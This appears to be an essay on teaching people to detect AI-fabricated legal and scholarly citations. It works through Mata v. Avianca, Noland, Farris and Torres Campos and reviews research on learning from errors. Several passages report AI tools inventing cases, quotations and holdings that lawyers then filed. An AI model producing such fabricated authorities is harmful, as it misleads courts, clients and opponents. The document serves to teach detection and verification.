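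Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted, or about 60%, and Lee's provisional figure for Britain is 64%. These shares may be high partly because a person without a lawyer often faces an opponent who has one, with a database subscription and good reason to check citations, while two unrepresented opponents may never discover each other's fakes. A lawyer could easily miss this and read the figures as proof that the problem belongs to other people. Courts also tend to let people without lawyers off with a warning, so a collection with the same proportions would make the consequences look mild.

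About two-thirds of the entries are American, which Charlotin attributes to the accessibility of American court information. A student in Manchester or Mumbai who trained on them would learn the wrong citation formats and databases.

The mix is also changing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI tools. If he is right, an outright fake from 2023 is a poor example of what students will encounter, and the collection needs new examples every year.

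### Fabrications outside law

Court cases are convenient teaching examples because a judge has usually written down what was wrong. Fabricated authorities also appear in other fields, but they are less well documented there, and the checks are different.

Scholarship is the closest to law, since its citations give journals, volumes and page numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. The fakes are scattered across many papers, though more common in fields that took up AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Journals and preprint sites stop only a fraction of them. The invented references also disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. A good teaching example from scholarship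 should therefore include a famous author's name, to show that such a name doesn't make a reference real.

Consultancies have published fabrications under their own names. Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* that KPMG had to face this in June 2026, over a publication about AI that contained many hallucinations. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded that Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund on a $440,000 report. That report attributed a quotation to a Federal Court judgment that does not contain it, which makes the report useful for teaching a mixed class of lawyers and officials.

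In journalism the invented source is often a person. Within two months in 2026, a website called News-USA Today quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. None of them exists, as a post on Techdirt pointed out. A reader can usually catch this by checking the organisation's staff list. An invented remark by a real person is much harder to expose, because no database holds everything a person has said. If a quotation can't be found in the text of a judgment, that is evidence against it, but checking a quotation from an interview may require finding the recording or asking the speaker. A collection for journalists should therefore include some items where the right answer is that nobody can confirm the quotation.

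### Which items to pick

Because the record is so lopsided, a teacher who takes whatever is easiest to find will end up with a collection dominated by invented American cases. It is better to decide first how many examples of each type of error to include, and then look for them. In the possible starting set below, the first six items come from entries in Charlotin's database, and the last is a real case that a search of a free database does not find.

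| Specimen | What is wrong | Check that reveals it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greenspan v. Greenspan*, in *Keaau v. Lawrence* (Hawaii, 2025) | No such case; its two reporter numbers belong to other cases | Citation search | AI suspected |
| *Royer v. Nelson*, in *Garner v. Kadince* (Utah, 2025) | No such case | Citation and name searches | ChatGPT |
| A judge's own earlier ruling, in *Vechtel v. Gershoni* (Israel, 2025) | Invented quotation | Finding the quotation | AI suspected |
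| A precedent described in *GNX v Children's Guardian* (Australia, 2025) | Misrepresented | Reading the passage | ChatGPT |
| *Afriedar v. Rosh HaAyin*, in *Mahala v. Clalit* (Israel, 2025) | Overturned | Citator | Takdin AI, a legal database tool |
| An article cited by an expert in *Concord v. Anthropic* (California, 2025) | Real article, wrong title and authors | Opening the source | Claude |
| *Walters v. Benedict College* (South Carolina, 2006) | Nothing | Name search on the web | Genuine |

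The set runs from easy to hard. A student can show that *Greenspan* is fabricated by looking up both of its numbers. The article in *Concord* is harder, because a search for the title finds nothing and the student may wrongly report that the article does not exist.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist, then submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. Students can find the fake quotations in the original filing with a text search, but they have to read the opinions to find the errors in the correction. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so students cannot easily dismiss him as someone who had never heard of the problem.

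A teaching collection needs genuine citations as much as fake ones. If all ten items in an exercise are false, a student who calls everything false gets full marks without learning anything. With five of each, the same student gets half marks, and the five wrong accusations are visible. Court orders seldom discuss correct citations, so the genuine items must come from elsewhere. Good sources are briefs filed before 2022 and the 500 Princeton excerpts that the researchers left unaltered, though the teacher still has to check both for human errors. Some of the genuine items should look suspicious, such as a real case with a mistyped volume number, because an over-suspicious reader will get these wrong.

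The cause of an error is often uncertain. In *State v. Smith*, which Nebraska's Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that passage. The court did not determine where the cases came from, and her denial does not prove that she used no AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out that a tracker run by the firm Axis Intelligence still listed generative AI as the system involved. In Spain, a lawyer submitted nineteen invented judgments to the Constitutional Court and blamed a database error without giving evidence. According to Charlotin, the court found the origin of the judgments irrelevant because whoever submits judgments has a duty to check them.

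In an exercise on checking, students need to find the error and can ignore its origin. But a lesson on how language models go wrong should use only cases in which someone admitted using an AI tool. In *Garner v. Kadince*, for example, the invented case came from an unlicensed law clerk's ChatGPT query, and neither lawyer had reviewed the petition before it was filed. Such cases are scarce, and only two of the fifty January entries name a tool.

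Each example also needs a source that students can open, which in law means the court's order and ideally the filing itself. Summaries go out of date. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, a magistrate judge imposed several sanctions on a lawyer, and the court later reversed them all and then reinstated two on other grounds. In the Ontario case *Ko v. Li*, the judge ended contempt proceedings against a lawyer who had promised to take training courses, but reopened the matter after it emerged that she had not been fully honest with the court. A teacher who copied an early summary of either case would be telling students something false about a real person.

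A traceable source usually leads to a name, so teachers should consider what is fair to those people. Court orders are public, but a lawyer who made one careless mistake does not deserve to be named in ethics courses for twenty years, and a self-represented litigant has even less reason to expect it. Lee generally removes personal names from the passages he quotes. A teacher can do the same on the exercise sheet and keep the full reference in the answer key. If the court only suspected AI use, the key should note that, along with any explanation the person gave.

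### Showing a fake without spreading it

When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata* on 22 June 2023, he discussed the fake decisions by name and attached a copy of the *Varghese* opinion to his order, watermarked "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". A law librarian who now writes for UNC Law Library spent that evening reloading Westlaw and Lexis to see how the databases would handle it.

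Both services took in the full text of the fake opinion and turned its citations, some of them to other fake cases, into live links. The librarian e-mailed contacts at the databases the next morning but did not claim credit for what followed. Within a few days both companies had removed the text, added disclaimers and put the opinion back as an image that people could view but software could not search or link.

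Castel had labelled the specimen clearly, but the label failed, presumably because the publishers' software extracted the words from the file and treated anything formatted like a citation as a citation. A watermark warns someone looking at the page, but it isn't copied along with the text. The following rules address that weakness and some related ones.

- Put the warning inside the citation, as in "925 F.3d [INVENTED] 1339". Anyone who copies the line copies the warning too, and software that looks for a volume, a reporter and a page in sequence is less likely to recognise it.
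- Show a complete fake opinion only as an image, with a stamp across every page. Current AI systems read images easily, so the stamp matters more than it did in 2023. Blind readers need a written description, which should explain the errors without reproducing the opinion.
- Turn off automatic links. Both publishers have occasionally linked a fake citation to the real case printed at that place, which makes the fake look confirmed. Link to the court's order instead.
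- Keep the specimens out of search engines. A page that discusses a fake case at length gives AI tools more material for a convincing summary of it.

The *Varghese* leak seems to have done little harm in court. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only the Fifth Circuit had cited *Varghese*, while describing the danger. However, *Varghese* is the most famous fake in American law, and a librarian was watching the databases that night. A fake from an obscure training handout would have neither protection.

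These rules conflict with teaching. Students can't practise detecting a fake citation that has "invented" printed inside it, so exercises need unmarked fakes. The safest arrangement is to hand them out in a closed class, with a heading on every page warning that some of the authorities are false, and to collect the sheets at the end. Students can then take home a version with the labels inside the citations.

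## Four court cases worked through as lessons

Exercise sheets give students practice at checking citations when told to, but teach little about how an experienced lawyer comes to file a fake or when somebody could still have stopped it. Students can learn this from a few whole cases. Sanctions opinions are good sources because judges usually make the lawyer explain what he did. These four come from American courts between 2023 and 2026. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers cited invented decisions and then defended them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, nearly every quotation was false. In *United States v. Farris*, every source was real. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, two opposing lawyers and the trial court all accepted the same fakes.

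### *Mata v. Avianca*: invented decisions and a defence of them

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart hit his knee on an Avianca flight to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, gives a passenger two years to sue. Mata's lawyers first sued in July 2020, but Avianca was bankrupt and the law barred suits against it. They had to start again in February 2022, after the two years had passed. To save the claim, they needed a ruling that the bankruptcy had tolled, or paused, the time limit.

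Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts. His firm subscribed to Fastcase, which gave him little access to federal decisions, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". In the first of several prompts that Castel reproduces, Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy tolled the time limit. The reply described the law in general terms and cited no cases. Schwartz then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT began to supply invented decisions. In every prompt Castel quotes, Schwartz asked for material on one side. Asking which courts had rejected the argument might have given him something to weigh against those cases.

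He also asked for the decisions themselves. In his declaration, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he recalled getting a "brief excerpt" each time, with a case caption, legal analysis and citations. He assumed the program was picking out the relevant parts. The excerpts were a reason to stop, because a research database that holds a decision will normally show all of it.

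*Affirmation in Opposition* (LoDuca, 2023), the brief that Schwartz wrote for LoDuca to sign, quotes two of the fake cases at length. A careful reader could have found faults in those passages without a legal database.

In the passage from *Varghese*, the Eleventh Circuit supposedly relies on a Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, for Congress's purpose in enacting the Montreal Convention. But the Court decided *Tseng* in January 1999, and the Convention dates from 28 May of that year. Congress also does not enact treaties. *Tseng* is real and its citation is correct, so it passes an existence check. It might also pass a hurried support check, because a search for "Montreal" would find the justices' discussion of an older agreement, Montreal Protocol No. 4. Castel confirmed that the quoted words are not in the decision.

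In the passage from *Zicherman*, the same court says "we have held" that a bankruptcy can toll the time limit, citing a 1999 Second Circuit decision and a 1987 Fifth Circuit decision. A federal appeals court doesn't describe another circuit's rulings as its own. The Eleventh Circuit did adopt the Fifth Circuit's older rulings after Congress split the two in 1981, but the 1987 decision came too late to be one of them.

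*Varghese* was also suspiciously convenient. It combined an international flight, a bankrupt airline and a late claim, and it was attributed to a federal appeals court. A lawyer who finds a ruling that fits an unusual problem so exactly should read that ruling first.

The longer text of *Varghese* that reached the court in April was worse. Besides the change of plaintiff, the passenger files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy as a tactic after losing his case, but is later in Chapter 13, a different procedure. The airline is also bankrupt, in China. The automatic stay halts suits only against the bankrupt party, so the passenger's own bankruptcy would not have paused his claim. Schwartz needed the case only for its point about bankruptcy, but a reader can't tell whose bankruptcy is supposed to matter. Some quotation marks never close, and the opinion breaks off without a conclusion. Its docket number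 belongs to an unrelated case against the United States attorney general. Another of the fakes, *Miller v. United Airlines*, applies the treaty rules for international flights to a crash on a flight between Denver and Colorado Springs.

The airline's lawyers exposed all this within two weeks, in a reply of 15 March 2023 that listed seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but left the brief in place. When the judge ordered copies of the cases in April, LoDuca asked for more time and wrote that he was on vacation, although it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca (2023), in *Response in Opposition to Motion*, swore that the attached texts might be incomplete because they were only what an "online database" made available. The database was ChatGPT, and Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT,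 judge is not amused*, spotted an arrow button from its screen in five of the scanned exhibits. The airline's lawyers looked up the docket numbers and found that they belonged to other cases, and the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit told Castel that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since at least 2010. Schwartz first admitted the truth on 25 May, ten weeks after the airline's reply.

Willison suspected a deliberate cover-up because he found it hard to make ChatGPT write a full fake opinion without obvious warnings. But he tested it nearly three months after the brief, and the program may have changed. Castel based his finding of bad faith on false statements and on conscious avoidance, the legal term for having strong reason to suspect something and deliberately not confirming it. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000, and to write to Mata and to every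 judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean soon after the airline's reply or his first orders.

Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm listed three of the fake cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then caught the mistake and corrected it. Willison hoped that the story would keep other lawyers from repeating Schwartz's mistake, but the lawyers in the next three cases all filed their briefs after the story had made news around the world.

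Three questions suit a class on *Mata*.

*Schwartz looked for* Varghese *and found nothing. What should he have done next?* A good answer names another place to look, because one failed search did not settle whether the case existed. Schwartz later conceded that a bar association library would have had Westlaw and Lexis. The answer should also say that if the second search fails, the case stays out of the brief.

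*Which faults in the quoted passages could you have found without a legal database, and what would they have proved?* Students should notice two faults, the date of *Tseng* and the borrowed "we have held". Good students will add that neither proves fabrication, but both are reasons to open the source.

*When did this stop being an honest mistake?* A better answer than the day of filing, which most students will probably choose, is 15 March, when the airline's reply gave Schwartz a specific reason to doubt seven named decisions. LoDuca also had the reply but did not read it. Withdrawing the brief that week would have lost them an argument and caused some embarrassment.

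### *Noland v. Land of the Free*: false quotations that the opponents missed

Schwartz went wrong while looking for cases, whereas the lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, mainly wanted help with his writing.

Sylvia Noland had sued her former employer on 25 grounds, including wrongful termination. The trial judge decided the case for the employer without a trial, and she appealed. The appeal judges found the case mostly unremarkable and published their opinion only because of the citations in her briefs. Of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief, 21 were false. The judges also found, as quoted in SoCal Appellate's *AI sanctions reach CA* (2025), that many quotations in the reply brief were false, many of the cited cases did not discuss the topic in question, and a few did not exist.

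Noland's lawyer told the court that he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the final text before he filed it. He said he had not known how often such tools invent legal sources. According to Proskauer's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (2025), he also acknowledged relying on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which goes beyond editing his prose.

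A student who has studied *Mata* knows to be careful after typing "find me a case" but may see no danger in "make this paragraph stronger". A language model asked to strengthen a legal argument will tend to add quotations from cases, because strong legal arguments contain them. If a lawyer checks every citation and then asks for a smoother version, the check no longer covers the document, so it has to come last, on the text that will go to the court.

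Searching the cited opinions for the quoted words would have exposed the problem almost immediately. Because 21 of the 23 quotations were false, a reader who checked one at random had a 91% chance of finding a false one, and a reader who checked two had a 1 in 253 chance of finding both genuine.

The employer's lawyers had good reason to try this but apparently did not. They asked the judges to make Noland's lawyer pay their fees. The judges refused because the employer's lawyers had never reported the fabrications and seem to have learned of them only when the court demanded an explanation. Noland lost her appeal, and the judges ordered her lawyer to pay $10,000. They also had the opinion served on his client and referred him for discipline, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions* (2025). The opinion was the first published in California on AI fabrications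 in court filings.

*The lawyer ran his brief through software to look for errors. Why was that not a check?* A good answer explains what the tool consults. A language model that reads a brief without opening the cited opinions can judge only whether a quotation looks right, and invented quotations do look right. The Princeton tests of automated checkers showed that software can be useful when it fetches the opinion and compares the words. A person who opens the opinion needs only a text search.

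*You act for the employer and have ten minutes to check the other side's citations. What do you do?* A good answer is to pick two or three quotations and search for them in the opinions. Stronger students will see that a sample can miss a false quotation. If only one of the 23 quotations had been false, a random check of five would have found it about 22% of the time. So a reader with little time should start with the quotations the argument depends on.

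*Were the judges right to refuse the fees?* The refusal gives lawyers a reason to read what their opponents file, and the court had done the work that the employer's lawyers skipped. But the employer had done nothing wrong and had to pay for answering a false brief. A good answer separates the client from its lawyers, because refusing the fees penalized the client for its lawyers' inattention.

### *United States v. Farris*: real cases, false contents

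Anyone who looked up every citation in the *Mata* or *Noland* briefs would have found at least one missing case and might then have suspected the rest. The same check would not have given John Farris's lawyer that warning.

Farris pleaded guilty to drug crimes in Kentucky, and the trial judge raised his sentencing range because he had led others in the scheme. His court-appointed lawyer appealed the increase. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes how the lawyer prepared the brief. A member of his staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw's owner, and used it to write a first draft. The lawyer then worked on the same file for six hours. He repeated the process for the reply brief.

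Three of the resulting quotations were false, and two of them came with a false account of what the court had decided:

- The brief quoted the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines as stating that "mere presence or knowledge" does not make someone a participant in a crime. The cited note contains no such words. It defines a participant as someone criminally responsible for the offence, convicted or not.
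- The brief cited *United States v. Washington* as a case in which the Sixth Circuit had reversed an increase "on similar facts". The court had upheld the increase.
- The brief cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. That defendant had conceded that he was a director. The court set aside the increase in his sentence because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved.

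All three pass an existence check. They also pass a quick check of the subject, because both cases are Sixth Circuit decisions on the guideline in dispute. The invented sentences are plausible as law, and a tired criminal lawyer would probably accept them. Searching for the quoted words would have shown within a minute that they weren't there. Reading the opinions would have revealed the worse problem that *Washington* supports the prosecution. The brief cited page 985, but the court upheld the increase on pages 983 and 984.

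The judges first grew suspicious because of the computer file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found the three quotations while reading the briefs. Before drawing a conclusion, they searched other relevant authorities for the same or similar wording and found none, so a simple mix-up between two sources was unlikely. The prosecutors had presumably answered the first brief before the reply came in, but the judges mention no complaint from them.

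On 23 February 2026 the court ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority he had cited, taken from Westlaw or Lexis, and to discuss each discrepancy. He also had to explain who wrote the briefs, whether anyone had used AI, and how he had checked the citations. He answered on time and admitted all of it. He said he had never used CoCounsel for an appeal brief before and did not know the program well. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined.

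The judges thanked him for his candour and imposed no fine. But they refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent the opinion to the chief judge for possible disciplinary proceedings, with copies to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. A new lawyer had to write new briefs, so Farris waited longer for a decision on his sentence. The judges added that a lawyer must know a tool's weaknesses even when a trusted legal publisher sells it, and they cited the study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues.

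The six hours are worth raising in class because this lawyer edited and added to what the machine produced, and probably felt that he had earned the right to sign it. Reading the three passages would have taken perhaps 15 minutes. Editing a draft directs attention to how the sentences read, which doesn't help catch false sentences that read well.

Students are given a brief in which every citation leads to a real case on the right subject, and are asked what they would do next. They should search each opinion for the quoted words, then read around the cited page until they know who won. For *Washington*, an answer that mentions only the missing quotation is incomplete, because the student should also have found that the court upheld the increase.

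A reader who can't find a quotation in the cited case should search for it elsewhere, as the judges did, before deciding that somebody invented it. The writer may have credited the wrong source. Until then, the reader can accurately say only that the words are not in the cited opinion, which is enough to raise with the other side without claiming that AI was involved.

Learners draft the letter they would send to the court if they found the *Anthony* error the day after filing. The letter should withdraw both the quotation and the description of the case, and admit that the defendant in *Anthony* conceded his role. A weak letter removes only the quotation marks and keeps the rest of the sentence.

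### *Torres Campos v. Munoz*: two lawyers and a court

When Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership, their dog Kyra stayed with Munoz. Two years later, Torres asked a San Diego family court for shared custody and visits. According to ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*, Munoz's cousin, a lawyer, represented her without charge and cited nonexistent cases in the filings.

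One of them was *Marriage of Twigg*, cited as (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926. Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers* quotes the appeal judges, who described an article on Reddit that presented *Twigg* as a "watershed" California Supreme Court ruling. The article claimed that custody decisions must consider the parties' emotional well-being.

The trial court turned Torres down. In many American courts, a lawyer then drafts the ruling as a proposed order for the judge to sign. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), the losing side's lawyer submitted the proposed order in this case, and it included the fake cases that his opponent had introduced. The commissioner hearing the case, a judicial officer, signed it.

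A search for the citation would have exposed *Twigg* at any of four points: when Munoz's lawyer drafted her filing, when Torres's lawyer read it, when he wrote the order, and when the commissioner received the order for signature. The citation's volume and year also don't match, because the next volume of the same reporter, volume 35, already contains decisions from 1983, such as *Carlos v. Superior Court*. And if *Twigg* were a watershed ruling by the state's highest court, forty years of later cases should cite it.

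At each of the later points, though, the reader had a better excuse for not checking. Torres's lawyer copied authorities that another lawyer had cited to the court. The commissioner had a draft from one side that relied on the other side's cases, so the opponents seemed to agree about the law. American judges rely heavily on opponents to challenge each other's authorities, and agreement between them normally means a point is safe.

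In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, describes how a fake case gains legitimacy by passing through genuine legal documents, and names the problem after money laundering. Once the commissioner had signed, the correct answer to whether any court had ever relied on *Twigg* was yes.

Torres then appealed, arguing that the order relied on fictitious cases. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, the California Court of Appeal agreed that the trial court had made an error, but held that Torres had forfeited the point (lost the right to raise it) because his own side had drafted the order and said nothing about the fakes. He had also failed to supply an adequate record of the case, so the order stood and he did not get his visits.

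Munoz's lawyer meanwhile cited *Twigg* again, in papers opposing an attempt to revive the appeal. This longer citation added the decision's full date and its place in other series of reports, neither of which was in the Reddit article. A language model seems the most likely source, but neither the lawyer nor Munoz explained where the additions came from. The judges ordered the lawyer to pay $5,000. California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions* (2026) attributes the amount, which was higher than in some other cases, to her lack of candour. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the panel also warned judges to verify authorities before they sign orders.

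*You have lost the hearing and are drafting the order. Which citations do you check?* You check all of them, and your opponent's most carefully, because this is probably the last convenient chance to object. A good answer is to record the ruling accurately and tell the court in writing that the cited case cannot be found. Students often overlook this option because they assume that a drafter must either adopt the ruling's reasoning or refuse to write it up.

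*At which of the four points would a check have helped Torres most?* It would have helped most when his lawyer first read the opposing papers, before the ruling. Exposing *Twigg* then would have removed an authority against him and damaged his opponent's credibility. By the time of the draft order, he could only hope the court would reconsider. Some students will argue for the commissioner's check, and they have a point about hearings where neither side has a lawyer and nobody else is likely to look.

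*Find the appeal decision itself and confirm that it is real.* AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* (2026) lists it as *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos and Munoz*, 118 Cal. App. 5th 1112. A student who searches only for "Torres Campos v. Munoz" may therefore find nothing and report a genuine case as fake. To answer well, a student needs to search by citation number and then explain why the names differ.

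### The four cases compared

In all four cases, someone other than the person who filed the fakes discovered them first. The airline's lawyers caught the ones in *Mata* in two weeks. The judges found them in *Noland* and *Farris*, although the opposing side in each case had a reason to read the brief closely. In *Torres Campos*, the objection came only after the court had signed the order. The table compares the four cases, which should help students recognise the same fault in a brief that doesn't resemble any of them.

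| Case | Type of fabrication | Missed check | Lesson for other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Non-existent decisions, later with texts to match | A second search elsewhere after the first found nothing | Leave out what you can't find, and withdraw it at once if you have already filed it |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | Mostly invented quotations, with some misrepresented and non-existent cases | Searching the opinions for the quoted words | Check the final text after the last edit, and read your opponent's quotations too |
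| *United States v. Farris* | Invented quotations from real sources, with two misrepresented holdings | Finding the quotation and reading who won | A real case on the right subject may support the other side |
| *Torres Campos v. Munoz* | Non-existent cases that passed from one document to the next | Searching for the citation at any of four points | Agreement between opponents is not evidence that a case exists |

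## How people learn from cases and from other people's errors

Law schools have taught from whole cases since 1870, when Christopher Columbus Langdell became dean of Harvard Law School. Until then, American law students had mostly listened to lectures and recited from textbooks. Langdell had them read the judgments themselves, which he published in a collection of contract cases in 1871, and questioned them in class about the facts, the arguments and the court's reasons. He believed that a student could trace a legal doctrine through a few well-chosen decisions and that most of the others were of little use for study. Other American law schools gradually copied him. Business schools developed their own version, in which the case often ends before the manager makes a decision, and the class has to make it.

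Students reading a case have to work out the lesson from the story, while in a worked example the teacher sets out the problem, every step of the solution and the answer. For *Varghese*, the teacher would start with the citation, search for 925 F.3d 1339, show that the page falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, search again by party name, and end with what the searches let a reader conclude about the case.

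Beginners learn a skill better by studying solved examples than by solving the problems themselves. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, calls this the worked example effect. The usual explanation is that searching for a solution leaves beginners little attention for why it works. Researchers first established the effect in subjects like mathematics, where a fixed procedure leads to the answer, but Renkl also recommends worked examples for subjects that have no such procedure.

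Looking up a citation follows set steps and nearly always gives a clear result, so a worked example suits it well. Deciding whether *Kaiser Steel* supports a sentence about the bankruptcy stay takes judgement, which students build partly by arguing over cases. Whole cases also show more clearly than worked examples why a competent person skipped the check.

The cases in a law school casebook are real, but an editor has shortened them and usually cut most of the citations. Students are asked to interpret the text on the page. Law schools teach citation checking separately, in research and writing classes, so a graduate can be very good at reading a case but have had little practice at doubting whether it exists.

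### One case or two

The standing criticism of case teaching is that students remember the story and miss the principle. Someone who has studied only *Mata* may conclude that lawyers shouldn't ask ChatGPT for cases. That lesson would not have helped the lawyer in *Noland*, who mainly wanted to improve his own prose, or the one in *Farris*, who used a legal publisher's product.

Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999), in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, gave business school students two training cases that illustrated the same negotiating strategy. Some students had to draw an analogy between the cases, and the others received them separately. Those who drew the analogy were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiations. In another experiment, undergraduates who had practised drawing analogies proposed the best strategies more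 often and settled for compromises less often.

In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), the same researchers told some teams to compare two cases and identify the principle, and others to analyse the cases one at a time. The teams then took part in a new face-to-face negotiation. Teams that had compared the cases were again more likely to use the strategy. Those that had analysed them separately did no better than teams with no training.

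That is a problem for ordinary case teaching, because a class that discusses one case a day does roughly what the unsuccessful teams did. Both sets of trained teams had the same two cases, so the difference in results must come from how they used them. Comparing the cases probably helps students look past the details. *Mata* and *Farris* involve different tools, areas of law and types of error, but in both, a machine wrote something about a source and nobody opened the source before signing.

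The negotiation experiments are also unusually relevant because the negotiators had to recognize for themselves that an old lesson applied to a new situation, as a lawyer must when reading a plausible brief.

Comparison does not always help. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, students who compared incorrect examples with correct ones learned no more than students who studied them in sequence, and in one case some learned less. The suggested reason is that comparing overwhelmed them. The negotiators were looking for what two stories had in common, whereas these students had to tell correct examples from incorrect ones in a subject they did not yet understand. A teacher can so be fairly confident about pairing two court cases with the same fault, but less confident about showing beginners a false citation beside a genuine one.

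### Showing people a wrong solution

An incorrect worked example contains a deliberate mistake, which the teacher may or may not point out. It is the closest equivalent in education research to a sample fake citation.

In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl taught people to solve probability problems. Some saw only correct solutions and others saw a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Learners who already knew a lot did better with the mixture on later, unfamiliar problems. Learners who knew little did better with correct solutions alone, since people have to know enough to see what is wrong with a step before they can learn from it.

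Researchers usually report the size of such effects as a standardised difference, written *d* or, with a small correction, *g*. It is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. At 0.5, the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group, compared with 50% when the difference is zero.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies and found an average effect size of 0.48 for worked examples in general. Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than studies that included incorrect ones. The most recent pooled estimate for learning from errors comes from *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss,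 2025). Across 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem-solving, erroneous examples had an advantage of 0.136. The average learner who studied errors would outscore about 55% of the comparison group, a difference too small for a teacher to notice in a class of thirty.

That figure is a reason to doubt that a stack of fake citations will train people by itself. But it averages good and bad teaching together, and Alemdag and colleagues found that learners gained more when the teacher explained the error or asked them to explain it. Barbieri and colleagues, by contrast, found that worked examples helped less when students also had to explain them. The two results may be compatible, because asking students for an explanation probably helps more when there is an error to explain than when the solution is already correct and clear. Until this is settled, it is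 safer for the teacher to provide the explanation.

Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reviewed 40 studies and reached a similar view, according to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary by a teaching centre at the University of Maine at Presque Isle. Errors can teach people both what to do and what to avoid, but how much they learn depends on the prompts and feedback, the difficulty of the task and what the learner already knows.

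Medical diagnosis is closer to citation checking than algebra is, because the reader has to find what is wrong in a record that looks coherent. Stark, Kopp and Fischer randomly assigned 153 medical students to study cases with or without errors. Half of each group then received detailed feedback, and the rest learned only the correct result. Students who received both errors and detailed feedback gained the most diagnostic knowledge. Differences in study time and prior knowledge did not explain this, perhaps because the feedback supplied what weaker students lacked. On a regular multiple-choice test, 52 of the participants also did better than 145 students who had not taken part. This is weaker evidence, because students who take part in experiments may be more motivated.

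The type of error may also affect how much people learn. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) expected it to, and in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* they gave 128 students computer code with syntax errors (errors in the form of the code), errors of meaning, both or neither. They describe the syntax errors as simple and the errors of meaning as complex. The errors in fabricated citations differ in a similar way. A beginner can see that a volume number does not match its year, but a misrepresented holding looks like any other sentence about a case, and showing it to a beginner without pointing out the fault would probably teach them very little.

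### Stories of failure

Unlike a worked example, which isolates one mistake, a story follows a person to the consequences. Firefighters call such accounts war stories, and Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, tested them on 59 experienced firefighters who were training for incident command, the job of directing the whole response to a fire. Two groups studied the same case studies, based on real events, but in one group's version the commanders made errors with severe consequences, while in the other's they handled the same fires without error.

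The firefighters who had read about errors were better at identifying problems on a new task and proposed more suitable actions. Joung and colleagues call this "some support" for learning from other people's errors, which is about as strong a claim as a study of this size allows. With about 30 people in each group, an experiment is likely to detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

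Bledow, Carette and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from others' failures*, ran a similar test on 50 social science students, who listened to five recorded stories told by fictional managers. One story is about someone opening an expensive coffee shop. In the success version, the owner pays for a market study, learns that students won't buy costly coffee and does well in the city centre. In the failure version, the owner skips the study, opens beside the university and closes within months. Both versions contain the same advice.

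The students then worked on a new case about an advertising agency. Two raters, who did not know which stories each student had heard, counted how many elements of the training appeared in the answers. Students who had heard about failures used 9.35 on average, and those who had heard about successes used 7.47. The effect size was 0.67, but with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2. Both groups offered about the same number of ideas from outside the training, so the students who had heard about failures had not simply written more.

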